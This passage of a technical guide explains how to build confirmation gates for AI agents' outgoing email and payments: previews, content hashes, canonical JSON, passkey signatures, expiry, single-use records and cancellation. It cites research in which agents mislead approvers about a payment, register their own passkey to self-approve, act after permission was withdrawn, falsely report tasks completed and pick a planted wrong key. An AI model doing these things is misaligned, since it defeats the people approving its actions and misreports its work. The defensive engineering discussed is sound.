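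A preview should also show what each link leads to. When the agent shares a folder, the preview should list the files in it, who will be able to open them and whether those people can edit them. For a link to an outside website, it should show the real destination instead of the link's text. The gate should decode the address without visiting it, because a visit would itself send out any data the agent had put in the address.

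ChatGPT has a preview of this kind. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a safeguard that looks for cases where information from a conversation would reach a third party. In some of those cases, the user sees the information and decides whether to send it.

The preview should mark passages that the scan found suspicious within their surrounding text, because a reviewer can't tell from an account number alone whose it is. However, a reviewer may read only the marked passages and assume that the scanner has cleared the rest. The preview can reduce this risk by listing what the scanner did and didn't check for, for example "checked for bank accounts and passwords, not for confidential plans".

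If the gate has redacted anything, the preview should show the message as the recipient will receive it, with a note such as "3 account numbers removed" at each gap. The reviewer can then check whether the remaining text makes sense and whether it still reveals the secret. The gate must delete the redacted text from the file it sends, because drawing a black box over a sentence in a PDF can leave the sentence in the file.

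Like the quiz proposal in UT Austin's slides, an email preview should show any scheduled sending time and any condition for sending it, such as "only if the auditor has not already received a report".

The preview is a copy of sensitive material, so the gate should show it only to someone who is allowed to read the data. A notification on a locked phone should contain no more than "an email is waiting for your decision".

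### Long messages and large files

All these rules are harder to follow when a message is long. The email company Nylas describes one solution in its account of building an MCP server that lets agents send mail through its service. Before sending, the agent must show the user the recipients (including blind copies), the subject and the first 200 characters of the text. The user must then type an exact sentence to confirm.

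Two hundred characters is very little. This opening takes up 192:

```
Dear Ms Weber, I hope you are well. Thank you for your
patience while we finished the quarterly supplier
reconciliation. Please find the summary totals below, as
agreed on the phone last week.
```

If the agent pasted the suppliers' bank details into the next paragraph, the user would confirm them without seeing them, since the confirmation covers the whole text. Nylas's list of what the preview shows also doesn't include attachments.

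The agent displays this preview itself, so the user depends on it to repeat the server's text accurately. Nylas chose this design because Postman, Cursor and Claude Desktop all froze when the company tried MCP's feature that lets a server ask the user a question directly. Each program was waiting for the tool to finish while the tool was waiting for the user. A gate can avoid both problems by showing the preview on its own web page or in its own phone app, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does.

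The reviewer must be able to expand any shortened preview to the full content, or they will be confirming text they had no way to read. Expansion works well for a letter, which takes a few minutes to read, but nobody will read 1,840 spreadsheet rows. Some designs disable the confirm button until the user scrolls to the end, but users can scroll without reading.

A summary shows the reviewer where to look. The safest kind lists facts that ordinary software can count or copy, such as the number of rows, the column headings and the number of bank accounts in the workbook preview above. A language model can summarise the meaning of a long letter, but instructions planted in the letter could make it leave something out. Hossain and colleagues warn that any summary becomes "a new point of trust". They recommend linking each statement to evidence that the reviewer can open, and marking where evidence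 is missing. Their interface displays one or two sentences saying that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the steps where the agent selected and copied the rows. They suspect that this is too brief when data has passed through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account for those cases.

For documents that people send repeatedly, the gate can show what has changed since an earlier version:

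```
Compared with the report you approved on 3 August:
  Recipients             no change
  Sheet "Totals"         9 values changed
  Sheet "Line items"     NEW, 1,840 rows
```

The new sheet is much harder to overlook here than in a full display. The comparison depends on the earlier version, so the gate should choose that version from its own records of approved messages and never accept one from the agent. It should also compare only with messages to the same recipients, because text the reviewer has already seen may be new to them. If nobody read the earlier version carefully, a reviewer who sees only the changes will miss any mistakes carried over from it.

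The reviewer of a very large file will leave most rows unread, even if the preview includes counts, marked passages and a list of changes, so it is often better to ask the agent for a smaller file. The auditor in the invoice example needs twelve rows of totals, which fit on one screen.

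## How does a content hash tie a confirmation to one exact message?

Suppose the agent has removed the line items, and the finance manager has read the preview of the new workbook and said yes. The gate has to record that answer so that it applies only to this email.

A reference chosen by the agent doesn't show what a person approved. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents that send each other evidence for their claims, gives the example of an agent that asks to read a file and labels the request `refund-81-approved`. If Alice approves the request, the agent can claim that she approved `refund-81-approved` and support the claim with a genuine approval record. To prevent this, PCM compares the tool and arguments of the approved request with those of the action the approval supposedly covers. The claim fails if they differ, and counts as unproven if the checker can't see the arguments.

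A content hash avoids the problem because the gate calculates it from the payload, so the agent can't pick a misleading one.

### The procedure

A gate that ties confirmations to hashes works through these steps:

1. Collect. The gate copies everything that would leave, including the attached files and anything the mail tool adds by default, such as a blind copy to an archive.
2. Normalise. It converts values with several equivalent spellings to one, so `Auditor@Example.com` becomes `auditor@example.com`.
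3. Write. It puts the result into canonical form.
4. Hash. It computes the SHA-256 hash of those bytes.
5. Store. It saves the payload, the files and the hash where the agent can't change them.
6. Preview. It builds the display from the stored copy.
7. Record. When the manager agrees, it saves a confirmation that names the hash, the manager and the time.
8. Send. It recomputes the hash of the stored copy, compares it with the hash in the confirmation, and sends that copy.

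Because the gate sends its stored copy, it needs only the number of the pending email from the agent.

If the agent submits the arguments again, ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built as a reference design, compares the hashes and refuses to run anything if they differ. This is better than ignoring the new arguments and running the approved version, because the agent may have found a mistake in the totals since the manager approved them, and the approved version would then be wrong.

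A program can also compare the two payloads directly, without a hash. The Python version of the check in *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, compares hashes and assumes that no two calls share one. Another version, written in the proof language Lean, compares the calls themselves and doesn't need that assumption. Direct comparison is the simplest method inside a single program. A hash is more useful when the confirmation has to leave the program, for example to go to a phone that signs it or to a log that shouldn't contain the workbook.

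### The invoice email as an example

JSON is a common text format that stores data as names and values. After the second step, the invoice email might look like this in JSON, with line breaks added for readability. The hashes are placeholders.

```
{
  "account": "finance@company.example",
  "action": "send_email",
  "attachments": [
    {"name": "reconciliation.xlsx",
     "sha256": "1111...1111"}
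  ],
  "bcc": [],
  "body": "Please find the summary totals attached.",
  "cc": [],
  "created": "2026-12-04T09:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T09:15:00Z",
  "subject": "Supplier reconciliation",
  "to": ["auditor@example.com"]
}
```

The object contains a hash of the workbook's bytes in place of the workbook, which keeps the object small. Any change to the workbook changes this inner hash, and therefore the object's text and content hash. The gate still has to keep the file to send it.

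The empty `bcc` list is included to record that the email has no blind copies, because a missing field could also mean that the software never checked for any.

The gate sets both times when it makes its copy, and reuses them if the agent submits the call again. If each attempt got new times, even an identical email would fail the comparison.

The canonical form is the same object without the added spaces and line breaks. It begins:

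```
{"account":"finance@company.example","action":"send_email","att...
```

Suppose the gate computes the hash `2222...2222` from this text and the manager confirms it. The agent then submits the call again with one changed recipient:

```
                   approved              submitted again
to                 auditor@example.com   auditor@example.net
all other fields   same                  same
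content hash       2222...2222           3333...3333

result:            REFUSED, nothing sent
```

The two hashes don't show what changed or how much. The gate has to compare the two payloads field by field to tell the manager something useful, such as "the recipient is different".

A hash can also change when nothing visible has. An Excel workbook usually contains the time it was last saved, so if the agent opens and saves the file without editing it, its hash will probably change. If the agent then submits the new file, the manager will have to confirm a workbook that looks identical to the old one. This is a nuisance, but it is safer than having the gate ignore differences that merely appear harmless.

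### Writing the same content as the same bytes

Different programs can write the same JSON object with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and each version would have a different hash. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form that removes these differences. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard, but several of the designs described below use it.

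| Rule | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Leave out spaces between elements | `"cc": []` becomes `"cc":[]` |
| Sort the names in every object | `account` comes before `subject`, whichever the agent wrote first |
| Keep the order of lists | The order may carry meaning, as in a list of steps |
| Write each number in one way | `4.50` becomes `4.5`, and `2e-3` becomes `0.002` |
| Write each character in one way | The code `\u20ac` becomes `€` |
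| Reject an object that uses a name twice | With two `to` fields, the preview might show one address and the mail tool use the other |

Because the rules keep the order of lists, an email to Anna and Ben has a different hash from the same email to Ben and Anna. Recipient order doesn't affect who gets an email, so the gate can sort the addresses when it normalises the payload.

The rules also leave accented letters as they are. A program can store é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen but have different hashes. According to Rundgren and colleagues, every program that handles the text must therefore pass it on unchanged.

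RFC 8785 deals only with how JSON is written, so a gate needs its own rules for values that mean the same thing. ASU writes email addresses in lower case, turns file paths into full paths and stores a shell command as a list of separate arguments. It also shortens web addresses to the protocol, host, port and path. A gate for outgoing data should keep the part after the question mark too, because an agent can put data there. ASU refuses any tool call with an argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, so the hash includes only what the gate can interpret.

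An error in these rules can defeat the whole scheme, however strong the hash function is. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. If two different actions produce the same bytes, a confirmation for one is also valid for the other. If the same action produces different bytes on the user's device and on the gate, the user may approve something other than what the gate reads.

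Numbers can cause both problems. RFC 8785 treats every number as a double-precision value, which holds only about 16 significant digits. The account number 9007199254740993, stored as a number, becomes 9007199254740992, so two messages that differ only in which of these accounts they name would have the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings (text in quotation marks).

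Programming languages also write the same number differently. Python writes the decimal 4200.00 as `4200.0`, while the canonical form is `4200`. Kodathala and colleagues found a fault of this kind in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's design calls for RFC 8785, but the software writes decimals in Python's way, so three of the five decimals they tried would have a different hash in a checker written in another language. Microsoft documents the difference in the project. The mismatch makes a checker reject valid approvals but doesn't let wrong ones through, so it is more a reliability problem than a security hole.

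Storing money as whole pennies or as strings avoids most of these differences. Developers should also run every version of the software on the same test cases. The open-source project Aegis does this with its Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust versions. An automated test compares the bytes from all four, so a difference shows up before release.

Aegis's rules aren't interchangeable with RFC 8785's. Aegis sorts field names by their Unicode numbers, while RFC 8785 sorts them by the 16-bit units that JavaScript uses. The two orders differ only for names with unusual characters, such as emoji, which Rundgren and colleagues say are rare. Still, a company should choose one set of rules and use it everywhere.

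### What the hash has to cover

Anything outside the hash can change after the manager's confirmation without any effect on the comparison:

| Left out of the hash | What could happen to the invoice email |
|---|---|
| The attachment's contents | The workbook with the bank details replaces the totals under the same file name |
| Blind copies | An outsider receives the email, and neither the auditor nor the manager sees the extra address |
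| The sending account | The email leaves from another mailbox, where the auditor's reply will also arrive and where the company may keep no log |

The sending account is the easiest to forget, since it doesn't appear in the tool call.

An action hash in a log may not show whether an email was changed. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' actions, includes an optional hash of the agent's name, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time. Two monitoring systems can use this hash to match their records of the same event, but it would stay the same if the recipient or the text changed. Anyone who relies on a hash in a log should therefore check which fields went into it.

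Hashing too much also causes problems. TYPO3's agent software hashes only the tool calls in the pending batch. According to TYPO3's design record, the conversation and various counters change in every round, so a hash that included them would make every confirmation out of date.

The content hash also doesn't record what the preview looked like. Bernstein, a small open-source project, therefore makes a separate hash of the whole approval card. The card includes the agent's stated reason, a risk score, the deadline, instructions for undoing the action and a hash of the tool's arguments. After an incident, the company can check what the card showed the approver as well as what the approver agreed to. This would help in the invoice case if the manager claimed that the preview never showed the second sheet.

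### The precedent in payment rules

The European payment rule mentioned earlier, under which a change to the amount or payee invalidates a bank's approval code, is called dynamic linking. It comes from *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the second chapter of the EU's Regulation 2018/389. The bank must also protect the displayed information from alteration throughout the process.

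The rule doesn't require a hash. The regulation's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) leaves the choice of technology open and mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options.

Some banks' code generators accept only digits, but European account numbers also contain letters, so someone asked the European Banking Authority whether the calculation could use only the account number's digits. The EBA answered that the code may include a meaningful part of the payee's account number "or none at all", as long as the bank still meets all the requirements. The bank could, for example, keep its own record of which payee each code belongs to. Similarly, a gate only has to store the hash with the manager's answer and compare it with the outgoing message's hash before sending. The manager doesn't have to see or enter a hash.

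The payment rule for batches would be too loose for email. When a payer approves several payments together, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees, but it doesn't have to fix how much each payee gets. An equivalent confirmation for a batch of emails would list all the recipients and attachments but not who receives which attachment. The gate should therefore hash the complete list of messages, as SUDP does for a batch of operations.

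The details of dynamic linking may change because the EU is revising its payment law. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved an agreement on 22 April 2026. The package includes a new regulation that covers strong authentication.

### Four designs compared

Four published methods tie an approval to content. Microsoft describes one in ADR 0030, a design record for its Agent Governance Toolkit that it accepted in June 2026. A group of university researchers published another, called SUDP. Google introduced the third, AP2 (the Agent Payments Protocol), for purchases by AI agents. The fourth is from the email company Nylas.

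| Design | What the hash or signature covers | Evidence that someone agreed |
|---|---|---|
| ADR 0030 | The whole action | A stored approval, without the approver's signature |
| SUDP | The whole operation and a one-time token | A signature from the user's device |
| AP2, user present | The purchase and the payment | The user's signature |
| AP2, user absent | Limits that the user set in advance | The user's signature on the limits, and the agent's on the purchase |
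| Nylas | Recipients, subject and text | None that the server can check |

ADR 0030 is close to the procedure described above. A language model can give advice, but its output can't replace a person's approval where the rules require it. The design leaves the display to the developer using the toolkit, so a company could combine a sound hash with a poor preview.

**SUDP** also protects the password or key that the action needs. A separate program, the custodian, keeps the credential in encrypted form. The agent proposes an operation, and the custodian issues a random token for it. The user's device displays the operation and signs this value:

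```
H( label, token, H(operation) )
```

`H` is the hash function, and the label marks the value as belonging to this step of the protocol. The same action on the device produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential.

When the approval arrives, the custodian marks the token as used, and the token stays used even if a later check fails. The custodian then checks the expiry time, recalculates the value from the operation it has received, and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed the operation, the two values differ and the signature fails. A thief who copied the custodian's storage would get an encrypted credential but not the key to decrypt it.

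Yu and colleagues say this works only if the user's device shows the complete operation, and if what happens afterwards is determined entirely by the approved operation, the stored credential and any files the operation identifies by hash. A mail server that added its own recipient after approval would break the second condition.

The SUDP paper defines seven security properties and proves that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting secrets in the custodian's working memory, needs special hardware. The paper reports an overhead of less than a millisecond per call, but Kodathala and colleagues point out that the design has not been empirically tested against attacks.

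AP2 uses signed records called mandates. According to the AP2 specification, a shopping agent assembles one mandate for the checkout and one for the payment, and obtains the signatures through a trusted display. Ordinary, predictable code must then check the mandates, even if a language model runs other parts of the service. The shopping protocol UCP requires the checkout mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature, and requires RFC 8785 for all JSON data. The buyer's approval therefore covers exactly the offer that the merchant signed.

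Buyers often want an agent to shop while they are away. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes how the user first signs an open mandate that sets limits and names the agent's public key. The agent later puts together a purchase within those limits and signs the final mandates with its own key. The user's signature here is a standing grant, and only the agent has approved the particular purchase.

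Kodathala and colleagues tried several ways of changing AP2 payments after the fact, and the protocol's checks rejected all of them. The amount is a single whole number, so nobody can hide a large payment behind a second figure that cancels it out. But a total budget holds only if the company using AP2 records what the agent has already spent. Without that record, two payments that each fit the budget both go through, even if their sum exceeds it.

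**The Nylas design** looks similar but proves much less. The agent first calls a confirmation tool, and the server returns a hash of the To, CC and BCC addresses, the subject, the text and a secret value stored on the server. The agent must include this hash when it calls the sending tool, and the server recalculates it from the message it receives. Nylas's documentation still lists this step as required before sending.

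A matching hash shows that the agent called the confirmation tool for this text and these recipients before it called the sending tool. It doesn't show that a person agreed. In the process Nylas describes, the user types "Yes, send this message" to the agent, but that reply isn't part of the hash, and Nylas mentions no other way for it to reach the server. The agent has a valid hash before the user answers, so only its instructions make it wait.

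Nylas says the hash is meant to enforce the order of the tool calls, and it does. To prove that a person agreed, the server would have to collect the person's answer itself, on a page or device that the agent can't operate, and withhold the hash until it has that answer.

Nylas also leaves attachments and the sending account out of its list of hashed fields. A user can connect up to five accounts when signing in, so unless another check covers the account, the hash would still match if the agent sent the approved text from the wrong one. If the hash included both items, a change to either would produce a mismatch.

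### One check for every screen

Even a sound hash works only if every route to approval checks it. In the TYPO3 case described earlier, the main approval screen compared hashes, but a second route, through the software's testing area, didn't.

TYPO3's developers moved the comparison from the screen that had it into one central piece of code that serves both routes, rather than copying it to the second route. The same code calculates the hash for display and for checking, because two separate versions could diverge over time and compare different things without anyone noticing.

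The software treats a missing hash like a wrong one. This matters for add-ons by other developers, because the code still accepts a decision without a hash for compatibility, but then refuses to act on it. Even a rejection must include the hash of the batch that the reviewer saw. Since the hash covers the whole batch, a reviewer can't approve one call in it and refuse another.

### A passkey that signs the hash

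ASU adds the user's signature, made with a passkey. A passkey is a pair of keys normally used to log in without a password. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays on a phone or computer, which uses it only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. To log someone in, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it. ASU puts the content hash into the challenge, so the device signs the action in the same way.

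For the invoice email, the process would work like this. The agent sends its call to the gateway and gets back only an identifier for the pending action. The manager opens the gateway's page on a phone, reads the preview and approves it with a fingerprint. The phone signs a hash of this object:

```
{
  approval_id:   the pending email's identifier
  digest:        the content hash
  grant_digest:  the hash of a standing grant, or null
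  nonce:         a random value
  tag:           "ASU-APPROVAL-v2"
}
```

The gateway verifies the signature with the manager's public key and stores the signature. When the agent later submits the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email.

The object's named fields keep its values separate. If the software joined the values together instead, the identifier `12` followed by `345` would give the same text as `123` followed by `45`, and one signature might be valid for two different approvals.

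As with the signed records described earlier, outsiders such as the auditor can check the approval for themselves. A gateway could instead protect its records with a secret key of its own, but then anyone with that key could have created them. In their mathematical model, Kodathala and colleagues found that this substitution removed the proof to outsiders but preserved every other property they checked.

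The computation takes very little time. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that required approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature. Checking a stored record later took 0.144 milliseconds. These figures exclude network delays and the manager's reading time.

### What the proof assumes

The researchers' proof that ASU runs only what the user approved depends on three assumptions. They removed each in turn, and the proof software Tamarin found an attack every time:

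| Assumption | What fails without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides from the gateway's display and not from the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the user approves it | The signature names the real payment |
| Only the user can register the first passkey | The agent registers a passkey of its own and approves its own actions | Each approval releases at most one action |
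| The page shows the same action that the phone signs | The page shows one action and gets a signature for another | The action that runs is the one the phone signed |

The assumption about registration is the easiest to secure. ASU requires a one-time code before it accepts a user's first passkey, and the user gets that code through a channel the agent can't access.

The assumption about the page is harder to remove, because a phone doesn't show the challenge its passkey signs. The user sees only what the web page displays. The agent can't alter that page, but an attacker who controlled the gateway could, and using a phone wouldn't protect the manager. That protection would need a device that builds its own display from the payload, as SUDP requires.

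The assumption about the user's attention is outside the software's control.

The model leaves out expiry times and any text that a standing grant allows the agent to vary. The researchers also assumed that two different actions never look the same in the preview, which they checked with automated tests but didn't prove.

### Whether a second device helps

The phone made no measurable difference in the researchers' tests, apart from three results that came from its extra option for standing grants. That option cut the success rate of emails to a new recipient from 20 per cent to zero when the simulated approver read the preview but sometimes overlooked a change. It raised the rate from 30 to 70 per cent when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later messages.

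The researchers' argument for using a phone relies on their threat model and proofs, because they didn't test an attacker who controlled the computer's display. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer may be able to change the prompt or click the button, but can't make the phone sign without the user. A company gains less from using a phone if it already runs the agent on a server separate from the manager's computer. It could show the prompt on the manager's computer and get the signature there, because many computers can also store passkeys.

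## When should a confirmation expire, and how often can it be used?

A matching hash shows that an email has the approved content, but it doesn't limit when or how often the email can be sent. If the finance manager confirms the corrected invoice email on Monday and the agent asks to send it again on Tuesday, the hash matches both times and the auditor gets the email twice. The hash would also match next month, when the company may have changed auditors.

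A gate therefore needs four more limits:

| Limit | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The gate refuses a confirmation after a set time | The email leaves after the reason for sending it has gone |
| One-time number | The gate puts a new random value in each request, and the reviewer's answer must contain it | Someone passes off an old answer as the answer to a new, identical request |
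| Single use | The gate marks a confirmation as used when it releases an action | The agent sends the same email twice |
| Cancellation | The user withdraws a confirmation before the gate has used it | The email leaves after the manager has noticed a mistake |

The one-time number, or nonce, matters most for messages that repeat word for word, such as a monthly payment reminder. If the hash covers only the message, it is the same every month, and a copy of July's signed approval would look valid in August. The sample approval in UT Austin's slides expires after 15 minutes and carries a random 128-bit number that the program accepts only once.

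The gate has to store the numbers it has accepted, and expiry keeps that list short. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker, a program that checks signed requests from coding agents. By default, the broker refuses requests with timestamps outside a 30-second window, so it needs to store only recent numbers. It writes each number to disk before accepting the request, because a restart would otherwise erase the list and let an earlier request through again.

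*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, adds that only a genuine, unexpired answer should use up the number. Otherwise, anyone who knew the number could void a pending request by sending an invalid answer.

### The invoice email, minute by minute

Suppose the manager's confirmation lasts ten minutes:

| Time | Event | What the gate does |
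|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager confirms the email | Stores the hash, the one-time number and the end time of 10:10, and sets the state to "approved" |
| 10:04 | The agent rewrites a sentence and submits the new version | Finds a different hash, sends nothing and shows the manager the change, which the manager rejects |
| 10:05 | The agent asks for the original email, and the connection drops before the mail server replies | Checks the hash, number and time, changes the state to "used" and sends; after the connection drops, records the outcome as "unknown" |
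| 10:12 | The agent tries again | Sends nothing and asks the mail provider what happened to the first attempt |

The original confirmation is still valid after the edit at 10:04 because nothing has left the company. A stricter gate could cancel the confirmation, since the agent may have found a mistake.

At 10:12 the gate refuses because it already used the confirmation at 10:05 and because the confirmation expired at 10:10. Either reason is enough. If the manager had accepted the edit at 10:04, the new confirmation would have lasted until 10:14. But if the gate had made an attempt at 10:05, it would still refuse to start another at 10:12, because each confirmation releases only one email, even if time remains.

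The outcome at 10:05 is "unknown" because the server may have accepted the email just before the connection dropped. Under Schrock's draft, the gate may record a failure only if it has authoritative evidence that the email did not go out, and a timeout, a crash or a missing reply does not count as such evidence.

### Changing "approved" to "used"

Two requests for the same email can arrive at almost the same moment, for example when an agent runs several workers. If the gate reads the state and then changes it in a separate step, both requests may find "approved" before either has written "used", and the auditor gets two emails. The check and the change have to happen as one indivisible step, which programmers call atomic. In a database, one command can do both:

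```
UPDATE confirmations
SET    state = 'used'
WHERE  id = 731
  AND  state = 'approved'
  AND  expires_at > now()
```

When two requests try to change the same row, the database handles them one after the other. The first request changes the row, so the gate sends the email. The row is then no longer "approved", so the gate refuses the second request.

The gate has to mark a confirmation as used before it sends the email. If it crashes between the two steps, the email may not go out, and the manager may have to confirm again. With the opposite order, a crash just after sending would leave a valid confirmation for an email that had already gone. *Agenra* follows the safer order and keeps a permit marked as used even if the tool then fails. Schrock also requires the gate to save a note that it is about to send. If the gate restarts and finds such a note without a result, it treats the outcome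 as unknown.

### Where to keep the record

In their audit of agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues tested whether an approval could be reused. They repeated the approved call, tried the approval on a different call, and restored an earlier saved state of the run before repeating the call.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI, the approval worked again after the researchers restored the saved state. These runtimes save a run's state so that it can continue after a pause or a crash, and that state includes the record that an approval has been used. Restoring a copy from before the email was sent also restores the unused approval. The approval had no one-time number or expiry of its own, so nothing outside the saved state could show that it had been used.

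The OpenAI Agents SDK passed the binding test but failed the single-use test, so a runtime can tie an approval to the exact arguments and still let it work twice. CrewAI's check before each call and AutoGen's code approval passed the single-use test because they ask for approval every time. Agno 3.0.9 and 3.0.10 ran a repeated call twice even when no earlier state was restored. Version 3.1.3 fixed that, but a call could still run twice after an earlier state was restored.

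Developers restore saved states for ordinary reasons, such as retrying a failed step, so a second email can go out without an attacker. Keeping the record of used confirmations in the gate's own database prevents this, because rolling back the agent doesn't change that database. If the company restores the database from a backup, it should void every confirmation issued before the restore.

All gates that can release the same action must also share one record. *EP Authorization Receipts* points out that a signed receipt, checked offline, can't prove that no other system has already acted on it. A company with one gate in London and another in Singapore, each with its own database, could send the invoice email from both.

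Many systems turn a confirmation into a single-use token, a short code that the agent presents when it acts. If the agent loses the reply and asks again, the system may issue a new token for the same confirmation. A gate that only checks whether each token has been used can then let one confirmation authorise the action more than once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (*Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, 2026) gave agents from three model families an unclear result, such as a timeout or a lost reply, after a high-risk action. In 39.8 per cent of 10,152 runs, the agent asked for an equivalent action again. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost reply and 24 per cent after a handover to another agent or a restart. Every run included such a failure, so these figures don't show how often agents repeat requests in ordinary work.

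The researchers' system, CapLease, keeps one lasting record for each pair of action and confirmation. A repeated request gets the existing record instead of a new permission. CapLease and an ordinary server database with the same rules both stopped all the repeats, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token. It depends on a stable identifier for each confirmation, so that if a phone submits the same confirmation twice over a bad connection, the gate counts it as one decision.

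### Settling an unknown outcome

An idempotency key is a label that the gate attaches to a request so that it can retry the request without repeating its effect. If the provider receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of acting a second time. The gate should create the key when it marks the confirmation as used, and save the key for any retry.

Building the key from the confirmation's identifier lets the provider recognise a retry without blocking a later email that has the same content. The key in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) is instead computed from the agent, the type of action, the payload and a "timestamp bucket", which is a rounded time. If software recalculated such a key in ten-minute buckets, the attempts at 10:05 and 10:12 would have different keys, and the provider would treat them as two emails.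 A key built only from the content would block next month's identical reminder.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if the provider guarantees that repeating the request with its original key will have no further effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. The guarantee lasts only as long as the provider stores the key, which is 24 hours in the paper's test.

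They also found that a model can pick the wrong key. When the prompt included an invalid extra key labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the correct key in 39. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly, but there is no reason to give any model this choice when the gate can store the key.

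Without a key, the gate has to look for the email at the provider. It can give each message a unique identifier and search the Sent folder for that identifier. Finding the email shows that it was sent, but not finding it may only mean that the email is still on its way.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often models repeated an action when no reply arrived, in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. The six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5 per cent of cases when the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, because they checked first, but in 56 per cent when the original request was still in progress and the check found nothing.

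Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this. A program that always completes the task when the first request is lost must send again at some point. If the first request is only slow and arrives after that point, the program has the same information when it decides, so it sends again and creates a duplicate. Waiting allows a safe decision only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

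The simulations compared waiting with keys. These are the shares of runs in which every required action happened exactly once:

| Method | Request delayed by 90 seconds | Request delayed by 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
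| Keys available for every action, with software that attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

In the tests with keys, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from retries with a changed key. A gate that creates and stores the key itself would prevent both problems.

Email is one of the harder cases. Li's simulated mail service, modelled on common practice, accepts no key, and its Sent folder takes two minutes to update. Checking a source that lags can make repeated actions more likely. Models repeated an action in about 30 per cent of cases when they could check such a source, but in only 13 per cent when they had no way to check, because they then usually asked a person.

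The gate should also switch off automatic retries in its mail software. In the simulations, these retries cut the share of runs with no missing or repeated action from 72 to 50 per cent. A company cannot rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since the agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate.

The published designs disagree about what to do at 10:12 if the provider does accept keys. Xu and colleagues would repeat the request with the same key, because that can't produce a second copy. Schrock's draft forbids reusing the authorisation or the identifier of an unresolved action. Schrock's rule is better for enforcing expiry here, because if the first attempt never reached the server, a retry at 10:12 would send the email for the first time, two minutes after the manager's permission ended. A sensible compromise is to repeat the request with the same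 key until 10:10, and after that only check whether the email was sent.

The check at 10:12 can end in three ways. If the provider has the email, the gate records it as sent. If the provider can show that the email did not go out and never will, the gate records a failure, and another attempt needs a new confirmation. If the answer is still unclear, the gate leaves the outcome as unknown and notifies the manager, who can ask the auditor.

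### Cancellation

Suppose the manager notices a wrong total at 10:04 and presses cancel. The cancellation and the change to "used" must go through the same record, so only one can succeed. If the cancellation comes first, the gate can't start sending. If sending has begun, the screen should show that it is too late to cancel, so the manager doesn't think the email was stopped. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 races between a cancellation and the start of an action, and the two never both succeeded.

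If the gate sends within a second of the confirmation, the manager has almost no time to cancel. A deliberate delay of perhaps 30 seconds, like the "undo send" option in many mail programs, would give the manager time to reconsider, with little downside.

Telling only the agent that an approval has been cancelled is not enough. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) withdrew permission while agents were preparing actions. The prompt included the rule that an action needs a current approval, but all five models usually went ahead if they weren't notified of the change, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it. A timely notice stopped nearly all unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

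In a separate test with coding tasks, agents tried to publish twelve changes after their approval had been withdrawn. Software that checked only the version of the target published all twelve, while software that also checked the approval published none. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agents published to a test site for which they had separate permission. A refusal therefore does not have to end the task if the instructions name an acceptable alternative.

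Cancellation is harder when one company runs the approval service and another runs the system that acts. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation for the exact action. The reservation expires, works only once, and is used up in the same step as the action. A cancellation after the reservation is issued would presumably come too late, so a reservation should last only seconds.

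### Standing grants

A standing grant is reusable by design, so it needs other limits. In ASU, the user can tick "allow similar" when approving an action. The gateway then writes the grant from the approved action.

The grant covers one tool in one session, and it has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an end date. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant expressly allows it to change. The grant can allow changes only to an amount, up to a maximum, and to ordinary text, up to a set length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed.

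A grant for short progress reports to the auditor might look like this:

```
tool:          send_email                 fixed
from:          finance@company.example    fixed
to:            auditor@example.com        fixed
cc, bcc:       none                       fixed
attachments:   none                       fixed
subject:       "Reconciliation status"    fixed
body:          any text up to 500 characters
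uses:          at most 5
total text:    at most 1,500 characters
ends:          Friday, 17:00
```

Data could still leak within these limits. A British account number in international format has 22 characters, so one message could hold 21 such numbers separated by spaces. Without the limit on total text, five messages could hold more than a hundred. The gate should therefore still scan every message and check the data-flow rules, and skip only the question to the manager.

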